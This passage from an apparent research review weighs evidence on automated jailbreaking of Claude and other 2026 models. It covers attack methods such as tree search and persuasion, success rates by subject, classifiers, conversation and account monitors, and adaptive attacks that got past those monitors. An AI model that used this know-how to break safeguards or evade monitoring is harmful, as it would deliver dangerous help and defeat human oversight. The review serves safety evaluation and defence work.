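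The adversary can improve the odds without a better model by training the attacker, allowing it more tries or giving it a person's best ideas. Each of these helped in at least one of these studies. An older model with such help may well outperform a newer model given only a general instruction to attack. The prediction that weak attackers fail is therefore more reliable for casual users than for the well-prepared adversaries that developers worry about most.

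An unchanged model can also become easier to attack while it stays on the market, as stronger attackers appear. Suppose the target with a score of 0.80 is still in service when an attacker with a score of 0.85 appears. The success rate predicted by the formula then rises from 15% to 45%. A developer who tested the target only at release, against the attackers of that time, would have no warning of this.

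For the June 2026 claim, the evidence makes it plausible that Opus 4.8 could get past some of Fable 5's learned refusals, particularly with an expert directing it. It doesn't show how often Opus 4.8 would get past Fable 5's classifiers, because Panfilov and colleagues measured how often models without such separate filters gave harmful answers. Hu and colleagues did not test any Claude model, so the high success rates they found for a small trained attacker may not apply to Anthropic's models.

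## Measurements on Claude models in use in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested how often an attacking model with no human expert directing it could get harmful answers from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was only a target, so the study provides no evidence on how well a jailbroken Opus 4.8 attacks other models.

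### How the study worked

The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, from malware and fraud to hate speech and bad medical advice. Franco had black-box access to the targets. An abliterated Qwen model with 32 billion parameters attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some months later, a newer abliterated Qwen model with 27 billion parameters attacked Fable 5.1.

The attacks fell into four families. PAIR repeatedly rewrites one prompt, and TAP searches a tree of prompts. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewrites a request once using a human persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to authority. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises to the request, such as encoding its text. Neither PAP nor H4RM3L uses feedback from the target.

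A quick scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks, and an answer counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models then rated it harmful. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. Each came from a different company, and none came from Anthropic, so no judge graded a model from its own developer.

The four-vote rule is strict in practice because one of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful. The other four rated 58.3% to 66.5% harmful. When Gemini did not rate an answer harmful, all four of the others had to do so for the answer to meet the rule. An earlier version of the study used three judges and reported different figures. The later version is the better guide because one of those three judges confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged answers.

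### Success by model and method

Only TAP and PAP ran in full against all three models, so their pooled rate is the fairest overall comparison.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP and PAP pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% (partial) | 4.70% (partial) | Not run |
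| Static disguises (H4RM3L) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fable 5 was the hardest model to jailbreak, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest. Each model faced 15,652 pooled attempts, so chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. But under tree search alone, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were only 18 successes apart out of 7,826 attempts each, too close to rank. Fable 5.1 had the higher pooled rate because persuasion worked on it 597 times, compared with 235 times on Opus 4.8.

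Persuasion takes the least effort of these attacks that worked, since it needs only one message and no search. Against Fable 5.1, it came within about a point of full tree search. Franco in one place calls persuasion the strongest attack on that model, but tree search is slightly ahead in the counts.

The pooled rate averages two attacks, and an adversary who tried both on every request would break a larger share of requests. That share would be at least the higher of the two rates and at most their sum, which gives 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5, 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1.

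Static disguises almost never worked. Franco applied six of them to every request, for 46,956 attempts per model, and got 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Even if each success was on a different request, the disguises worked on only about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. This fits Anthropic's launch report that 30 publicly known techniques all failed on Fable 5.

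Just over half of the successful attacks succeeded on the first step of a tree search that could run for up to three, with 247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. Those totals don't match the 393 and 685 successes that the study reports elsewhere, so the shares are approximate. Franco concludes that further steps gain an attacker little. That is reasonable for steps two and three, but it may not hold for much longer attacks. Hu and colleagues had far more success with 120 tries than with one, although on other targets.

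The early successes also complicate Franco's main explanation that adaptive attacks do best because they respond to refusals. In TAP's usual form, the attacker writes its first batch of prompts before reading any reply. If the institute's version works the same way, about half of the tree search's successes needed no adaptation. On Fable 5, the first step succeeded on roughly 3.2% of the requests, compared with 0.42% for one-shot persuasion, so writing several drafts and discarding the weak ones may have helped a good deal. On Fable 5.1, however, one-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of the requests and the first step on about 4.7%.

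### Refusing more often and being harder to break

Fable 5 often returned nothing at all. A blank reply cannot be harmful, so blanks lower the success rate even if the model is no harder to break when it does reply. The two factors multiply:

success per attempt = share of attempts answered × success per answered attempt.

Tree search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 attempts on Fable 5, or 5.02%. Franco reports a success rate of 9.74% among the attempts Fable 5 answered, which implies that it answered about 4,035 of them, or 51.6%. The study reports a higher answer rate for Fable 5, 56.1%, because that figure includes the persuasion attempts, which Fable 5 answered more often.

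The same division gives approximate answer rates for the other models and for persuasion.

| Target | Answered under tree search | Success among those | Answered under persuasion | Success among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.13% | 98% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | 52% | 9.74% | 61% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | 73% | 12.07% | 80% | 9.50% |

Removing the blank replies nearly eliminates Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search, but the differences between the models under persuasion remain. Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's lead under tree search to how often it declined to reply, and treats its resistance to persuasion as a real difference in robustness.

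Suppose two models each receive 1,000 attack prompts. The first leaves 900 blank and gives harmful help in 10 of the other 100 cases. The second answers all 1,000 and gives harmful help in 100. The first model protects the public better as it stands, because it gives harmful help a tenth as often. But both models give harmful help in 10% of the cases they answer, so the first model's advantage comes entirely from the prompts it leaves blank. If its developer made it answer every prompt, and the new answers were harmful at the same rate as the old ones, it would give harmful help as often as the second model.

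A cautious system also blocks harmless requests, so developers have a reason to make a model answer more. Anthropic reports that it updated the safeguards on Fable 5.1 to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. This may partly explain why Fable 5.1 answered more of the attack prompts. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study does not show how many harmless ones each model would have left blank.

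The rates among answered attempts are still not directly comparable, because Franco counted only the attempts each model answered, and the 52% that Fable 5 answered are a different set from the 84% that Opus 4.8 answered. If Fable 5 left the most blatant requests blank and would have refused them in words anyway, excluding them makes it look weaker than it is. If the blanks were mostly on requests where it would have complied, excluding them makes it look stronger. Comparing the models only on requests that all three answered would reduce this problem.

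"Answered" here also means only that the reply contained some text, so a written refusal counts as answered. A blank reply may have come from the model, a classifier or the hosting service, and the durability of the protection would depend on which one produced it.

### Different weaknesses in each model

The overall ranking doesn't hold for every subject. These rates pool tree search and persuasion.

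| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.47% | 4.40% | 12.60% |

On cyberattacks alone, Opus 4.8 ranks last by a wide margin. Its weakest subcategories include phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, and exploit development, at 21.9%. No attempt on exploit development succeeded against either Fable model.

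Fable 5.1 did worst on subjects where a request can easily sound professional. Attacks on it succeeded 45.6% of the time on psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any model in any subcategory, and 31.7% of the time on white-collar crime. Fable 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the three models but the highest on misinformation, at 21.7%.

Pliny also claimed to have gotten help with psychological manipulation from Fable 5, but the 45.6% figure is for Fable 5.1, so it is not evidence about that claim.

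On child safety requests, attacks succeeded 77 times in total against Fable 5 and 75 times against Fable 5.1, but these similar totals hide two opposite changes. Tree search's success rate fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, while the number of successful persuasion attacks rose from 1 to 34.

The averages also give every request equal weight. About a fifth of the requests belong to a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, and psychological and market manipulation. A confirmed jailbreak in this study can therefore be far from meeting Anthropic's strict definition of a "true" jailbreak. The rates are better evidence of how reliably each model refuses than of how much serious harm its answers could cause.

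### Whether Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5

The study's most surprising result is that the pooled rate tripled between a model and its successor. The main reason for doubt is that the attacker also changed, which could account for some of the rise. Franco replaced the older Qwen because it was no longer the strongest attacker available, and Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeed more often.

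Franco argues that the new attacker cannot explain the whole gap between the two Fable models, because a stronger attacker should improve every method by about the same factor. The study's discussion of its limits puts the gap at 16-fold under persuasion and, among answered attempts, "exactly zero" under tree search. The study's table contradicts the zero, with 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, which is about a quarter higher. The persuasion figure is also slightly off, since the counts give 18-fold over all attempts and 14-fold among answered ones.

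It is also doubtful that a stronger attacker helps every method equally. One-shot persuasion depends on the quality of a single message, while a tree search can make up for poor drafts by generating more. An attacker that writes better might therefore help persuasion most, where the gap is widest.

The capability-gap formula from Panfilov and colleagues allows a rough check on how much of the rises the change of attacker could explain. If the old attacker scored 0.70 on the exam, the new one would have to score about 0.77 to explain the whole rise under tree search, from 5.02% to 8.75%, which is an ordinary improvement between generations. To explain the rise under persuasion, from 0.42% to 7.63%, the new attacker would have to score about 0.93. A jump that large is much less likely between two models of similar size, although the researchers did not fit the formula to this kind of persuasion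 attack.

Franco also cites the fall in child-safety successes under tree search, since a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. The fall shows that at least one change came from the target, but not how much the new attacker contributed to the other results. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible and its size uncertain. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer Qwen would largely resolve this uncertainty, but Franco had not done so.

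The quick scorer for the tree search also changed between rounds, which may have made Fable 5.1 look better. A separate model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored the first round, while the attacker scored its own attempts in the second. The five judges saw only the answers that the scorer flagged, so they could not catch jailbreaks it had missed. They upheld 59.9% of the flagged tree-search answers from Fable 5 and 93.8% of those from Fable 5.1. Kritz and colleagues had found that attackers graded themselves too generously, but this attacker seems to have been cautious, so it may have missed more real successes than Qwen3.7 Max did.

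The choice of voting rule affects the result less. Fable 5 had the lowest rate whether one vote was enough or all five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 was slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough (10.39% against 9.91%), but Fable 5.1 was worse when three or more were required.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
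| Four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Requiring five votes instead of four cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to about a quarter and the rate for Fable 5.1 only to half, although Franco describes the change as cutting every model's rate by a similar factor. The judges evidently had fewer doubts about Fable 5.1's harmful answers.

People have not checked these judgments on a large scale. Franco read a small random sample of the persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had counted as successes. About a fifth of the answers opened with what looked like a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. Franco agreed with the judges that these were jailbreaks. A reviewer who read only the first lines would have called them failures, so a future audit has to use complete answers.

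### Missing tests and missing safeguards

PAIR's coverage is too uneven for a close comparison. It covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of its cost and never ran the static disguises on that model. The study therefore does not rule out that Fable 5.1 became weaker against them too, though the near-zero rates on its predecessors make a large weakness unlikely.

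The study also did not model the full set of safeguards around a commercial product, such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring. Franco expects these to make real attacks less successful. Filters probably do, as does monitoring that leads to closed accounts, but system prompts could make attacks more or less successful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested models under system prompts that gave them different personalities, based on the five traits psychologists commonly use. Robustness varied with the personality, so a model that resists attacks by default may resist them less well once a company configures it as, for example, a cheerful assistant.

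When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the system reroutes it to Opus 4.8. On cybersecurity, tree search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% of the time against Fable 5. Rerouting could therefore make a harmful answer more likely than if the system returned nothing, although the answer would come from a less capable model, which limits the damage.

Flagged requests do not seem to have been rerouted to Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests. If Opus 4.8 had answered many of them, Fable 5's results should have shown the same weakness on ransomware and exploits, and they hardly did. Classifiers may have stopped the replies and sent nothing instead, which would explain some of the blanks. This is a guess, because the study does not identify where the blanks came from.

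### Developers' results and outside tests

Before Fable 5.1, each Anthropic release had seemed to resist more of the jailbreaks that worked on the one before. 0DIN, an outside tester, reached this conclusion after trying jailbreaks from its catalogue on successive models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is probably too low, because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short.

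Tests that use known jailbreaks tend to favour newer models, because developers can train against techniques already in circulation. Developers can prepare less for an attacker that writes a new prompt for each request. Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 agree with 0DIN's ranking, but the results for Fable 5.1 are a strong reason not to extrapolate the trend.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is compatible with Franco's results, because thousands of narrow successes could occur without a critical jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the critical level, the top of its draft scale, for the most serious techniques, while Franco counted any single harmful answer that enough judges confirmed. Anthropic also describes the underlying model's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous version.

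On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the successor to Fable 5.1. The new pair again share one underlying model, and Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Franco's study does not cover Fable 5.2. Because the rate changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, neither model's rate is a safe estimate for Fable 5.2, and an independent team would have to repeat the attacks to measure it.

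Jailbreak resistance has also both risen and fallen across OpenAI's releases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques and says the gains extend to longer tasks. The next release was GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. In a commentary on its system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response.

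The 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse is not comparable to the 8.52% for Opus 4.8 under tree search. OpenAI counted refusals on its own cybersecurity tests, while Franco counted confirmed harmful answers across ten subjects. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless or harmless reply, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show how the model behaves when it answers.

The available evidence on Gemini 4 describes its protections but does not measure them, so there is no attack success rate to compare with Claude's. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a company blog post, reports that Gemini 4 Argon added real-time screening when it became generally available through Google's API in October. It also reports that Gemini's safety training leads it to refuse most obvious single-message attacks, so attackers spread a request over several turns or hide instructions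 in material the model retrieves. This is consistent with the failure of static disguises on Claude.

The most informative outside test of a newer model measured the model's own refusals separately from the effect of its classifiers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests on several versions of the model with different safeguards. One task consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request in the task without help from the classifiers.

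Every version with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product could not have told whether the model refused on its own or relied almost entirely on its classifiers. The result covers one task and doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The repair was quick, but a perfect score on the task that exposed the problem is limited evidence that the model would refuse new, related requests.

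## Tests of defences beyond refusal training

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much a product can depend on safeguards other than the model's own refusals. Such safeguards include training models not to write attacks, monitoring whole conversations, screening the target's output, and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. Output screening has the longest record of testing, much of it on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

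### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic calls the list of rules behind the classifiers a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping anyone acquire restricted chemicals.

Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They created more examples by translating and rewording these and by applying known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model write new attacks to use in building the defence. They then fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and added many ordinary requests to limit false alarms.

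The classifier that checks the answer updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

### Two systems in 2025

Sharma and colleagues evaluated two systems, but people in their study attacked only the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

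Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. At full detail, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across several reports. Some participants used other language models to help develop their attacks.

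The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product, so the trial is evidence of what a very strict classifier can do.

The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation and tested it on a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, including techniques absent from its training. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computation rose by 23.7%. False refusals rose more for chemistry questions. Because the attempts were fixed, the 4.4% does not estimate how often attacks that adapt to the classifiers would succeed.

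Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. The study of the prototype reports no universal jailbreak, so the bug bounty was probably a separate trial.

Sharma and colleagues also tested different set-ups on a random tenth of the prompts from the human trial. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a refusal-trained model to about 14%. Adding the classifier on the user's prompt cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one on the answer cut it to 0.5%. The comparison probably understates the value of refusal training, because participants had written these prompts for a model that already had it.

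### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a rebuilt version of the first-generation defence and three newer designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
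|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. This low overhead is its clearest improvement over its predecessor.

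The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker, because the counts of flaws are so small. If the final system had the same rate of flaws as the two-stage design, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first generation's rate, the chance would have been about 12%.

The reported false refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073% of real requests, so most of the fall did not come from the new design. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures are also not directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of requests.

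Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design either, but experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to treat a failed bounty as evidence about its participants and the time they had.

Techniques for getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two techniques similar to those that had worked on the first generation of classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers warn that other techniques may do less damage, so developers cannot rely on jailbreaks producing poor answers.

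### What changes for an automated attacker

Without a classifier, an attacker only needs the target to comply. With one, two systems must fail on the same exchange:

chance of success per attempt = chance the target complies × chance the classifier misses the answer.

Suppose the target complies on 10% of attempts and the classifier misses 5% of the resulting answers. The classifier then cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 0.5%. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would still succeed about 39% of the time. But on average the classifier would block 19 answers before the first success, and the provider could investigate those blocks.

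The true miss rate could be higher if whatever misleads the target also misleads the classifier. Safeguards that make different mistakes help reduce this risk. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier protected better than combining the two classifiers.

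Blocks also give the attacker less information. The attackers that Kritz and colleagues tested could learn from partial answers, but a blocked answer contains nothing to build on. The attacker can still learn from a visible block which drafts to abandon, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that a fully automated attack using only this feedback has defeated Constitutional Classifiers.

A provider could hide the fact that it has blocked a request, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic had already backed away from hidden limits on Fable 5 after complaints.

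Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks of Fable 5 slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. To do this, the company has to recognise when many blocked requests are part of the same attack.

### Watching conversations and accounts

A detector that sees only one message can miss an attack that builds up gradually. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector that processes each turn separately and combines the results into one score for the conversation. The detector outperformed many alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations unlike those it was trained on. The study leaves robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

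*Conf-Guard* (2026) introduces another multi-turn detector. Some of its test conversations use the human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected, with a model supplying the target's replies. Because these prompts are fixed, they can't test whether an attacker could learn from the detector's verdicts. The detector has a statistical guarantee, but such guarantees normally assume that new conversations resemble the ones used for calibration, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to make them different.

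Monitoring an account can reveal patterns that no single conversation contains. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge them together. They measured detection by the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, keeping past prompts raised this figure from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Users who anticipated the monitor could cause many more false alarms, and anyone with several accounts could split their prompts among them.

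To catch attacks spread over many accounts, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar activity from different users (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). It sends a group to a language model for review only when enough weak signs of an attack accumulate. In simulated traffic, it caught these distributed hacking campaigns about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no added delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew, so it may be smaller on the largest services.

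Testers with full access to the monitor's design then attacked it for two months, and the researchers used the results to improve it. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. An automated loop is likely to produce a similar pattern because it sends many versions of one request.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of PAIR whose only feedback was whether the defence had blocked each message. PAIR could send up to 9,600 messages for each of 35 HarmBench requests. For 80% of the requests, it got past a classifier that judged each message separately. This fell to 9% when the defence also judged similar messages as a group. The study did not check whether a target model would have answered the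 messages that got through.

The added protection raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, that would mean 35,000 wrongful blocks instead of 3,500. Sabolić and colleagues built their defence from general-purpose models, and a specially trained system might make fewer mistakes. They also found that attackers who knew the general design could adapt and get past the defence on nearly all the requests.

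### Stopping the model that writes the attacks

A developer can also train its models to decline the attacker role. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly declined that role in experiments by Kritz and colleagues, but this is an observation about one model. A proper test would compare the same model with and without this training.

Even reliable refusals may only delay an adversary. The software in *ADVERSA* ended a run when the attacker model refused twice in a row, but an adversary can start a new session or switch to another model.

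The attacking model's provider can also look for accounts that run these loops. Their logs might include a stated aim of breaking another model, many drafts of the same request and copies of the target's refusals. If one company runs both models, as in Pliny's claim about Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it could in principle match the drafts from one with the messages sent to the other. Two separate companies would each see only their own part of the exchange. Anthropic lists analysis of past misuse patterns among Fable 5's safeguards, but its redeployment announcement gives no detection rate.

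Neither defence works against an open-weight attacker model, because the operator can remove its refusals and run it without an account. The provider of a commercial target model still receives the attack messages and can screen them, but if the target is also a downloaded model, the operator can leave out any classifier.

Both measures would also hinder legitimate safety testers, whose work can look exactly like an attack. Franco used abliterated attackers to avoid refusals, and other outside researchers may have to do the same if commercial models become stricter, which would leave them testing the strongest targets with weaker attackers. OpenAI does not have this problem, because it can use internal models without refusal training.

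Cybersecurity testers already face such restrictions. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work until it can better limit access to people it trusts. All three involve attacking systems with permission to find their flaws. It also blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, to leave what it calls a safety margin.

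Approved organisations can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Any researcher can report a suspected Fable 5 jailbreak through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, but reporting one does not give an independent researcher access to a model that will help with the testing.

### Training on a model's own failures

Developers can run the same attack loop on their own models before release and train them to resist the attacks that succeed. The main uncertainty is whether a model trained this way learns to resist attacks in general or only the ones the attacking model found.

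*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, so that each had to respond to the other's improvements. This improved safety by 17.33% compared with training the defender against an unchanging attacker, and the model also scored higher on a general test of helpfulness. The defender strongly resisted three adaptive methods, including PAIR and a multi-turn attack. It had trained against a different attacker, so this is encouraging evidence that the gains carry over to other attacks.

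OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against several defenders at once. The training rewarded the attacker for valid attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. It used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

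To see whether the gains extended beyond the training data, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also ran tests in which they withheld from training whole sets of tasks and the field of agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89%. With one grading error corrected, the results also showed that it resisted every attack in a human-written collection from a 2025 competition.

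In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query each target model and revise its attacks. Fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, a lower rate than on earlier models. However, GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The human attacks came from a source unfamiliar to GPT-5.6, but they could not be revised during testing.

All these results are for prompt injection. GPT-Red's training included attempts to jailbreak refusals, but the attacks OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would refuse a harmful request from its user.

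Variety in the training attacks seems important for wider resistance. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training an attacker and defender together can work but tends to narrow the range of attacks, which may leave the defender vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Wallace and colleagues often saw the same narrowing with a single defender and reduced it by using many defenders. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, the attacker produced more varied attacks when it trained alongside a defender than when it trained alone. Joint training evidently doesn't guarantee variety, so developers need to measure it.

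### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker

Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can look much stronger than it is until someone tailors an attack to it. The table lists the most demanding test in each study or announcement.

| Defence | Most demanding test |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 prototype | People, for over 3,000 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers, cheaper 2025 version | Fixed attacks |
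| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 final system | People, for over 1,700 hours |
| Fable 5's combined safeguards | An adaptive automated attacker with 400 turns, and people |
| Multi-turn detector with one score per conversation | Recorded conversations unlike its training data |
| Monitor linking several accounts | People with full access to its design, for two months |
| Classifier judging groups of similar messages | Adaptive model attackers that also adapted to the defence |
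| Joint training in *Chasing Moving Targets* | Three adaptive attack methods |
| GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks | GPT-Red as an adaptive attacker, for prompt injection only |

Even the adaptive tests vary in strength. Sabolić and colleagues ran PAIR with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger attacker using the same method might have succeeded on more than 9% of the requests. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker, but GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks and might do worse against an equally capable attacker that it had not been trained on.

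## What automated attackers imply for the durability of safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is durable if the model keeps refusing harmful requests as attackers improve. It can therefore fail when a stronger attacker appears, even if the model hasn't changed.

Resistance to changes in a model's weights is separate from resistance to prompts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which normally refuses harmful requests, on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. Anyone who can retrain a model this way has little need for jailbreak prompts. Durability against prompts therefore matters most for models that a company runs for the public, because their users can only send text.

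### The argument from "alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for a dynamic in which successive generations of more capable models erode alignment instead of strengthening it, because people can turn the newer models' reasoning against the safeguards of older ones. They warn of a feedback loop that could weaken the security of all models. The argument has four premises:

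- A willing attacker is always available.
- That attacker is strong enough to break the targets people care about.
- Attempts are cheap.
- Targets do not improve faster than attackers.

The term covers two claims. The first is that an old model becomes easier to break as new attackers appear. This claim needs only the first three premises, since the target stays the same, and the capability-gap measurements support it. The second is that models in general are becoming less safe, which would require this year's attackers to do better against this year's targets than last year's attackers did against last year's. Hagendorff and colleagues did not test this. Their attackers and targets came from roughly the same period, so the study cannot show a trend. A feedback loop would also require broken models to make the next attackers stronger or the next targets weaker, and the study doesn't identify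 a way for that to happen.

Anyone with the hardware can privately run an abliterated model as an attacker. Such models may not be the strongest available, and if the leading companies train theirs to refuse the attacker role, adversaries will have to use weaker ones. This would help, but open-weight models are also improving, and Franco used one with 32 billion parameters to get 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 across four kinds of attack.

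Whether such an attacker is strong enough depends on what the adversary wants. Pooled success rates of 2.72% to 8.19% on the three Claude models are plenty for someone who would accept any of several thousand harmful answers, but much less useful to someone who needs a particular one. Franco argues that with millions of interactions a day, rates like these amount to a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates apply only to deliberate attacks, and most interactions are not attacks. The amount of harmful output therefore depends on how many people run such attacks, which the study did not measure.

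### What repeated attempts add

Cheap attempts matter only if trying again works, and that depends on why most attempts fail.

Suppose 5% of attempts succeed. If every try at every request has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is

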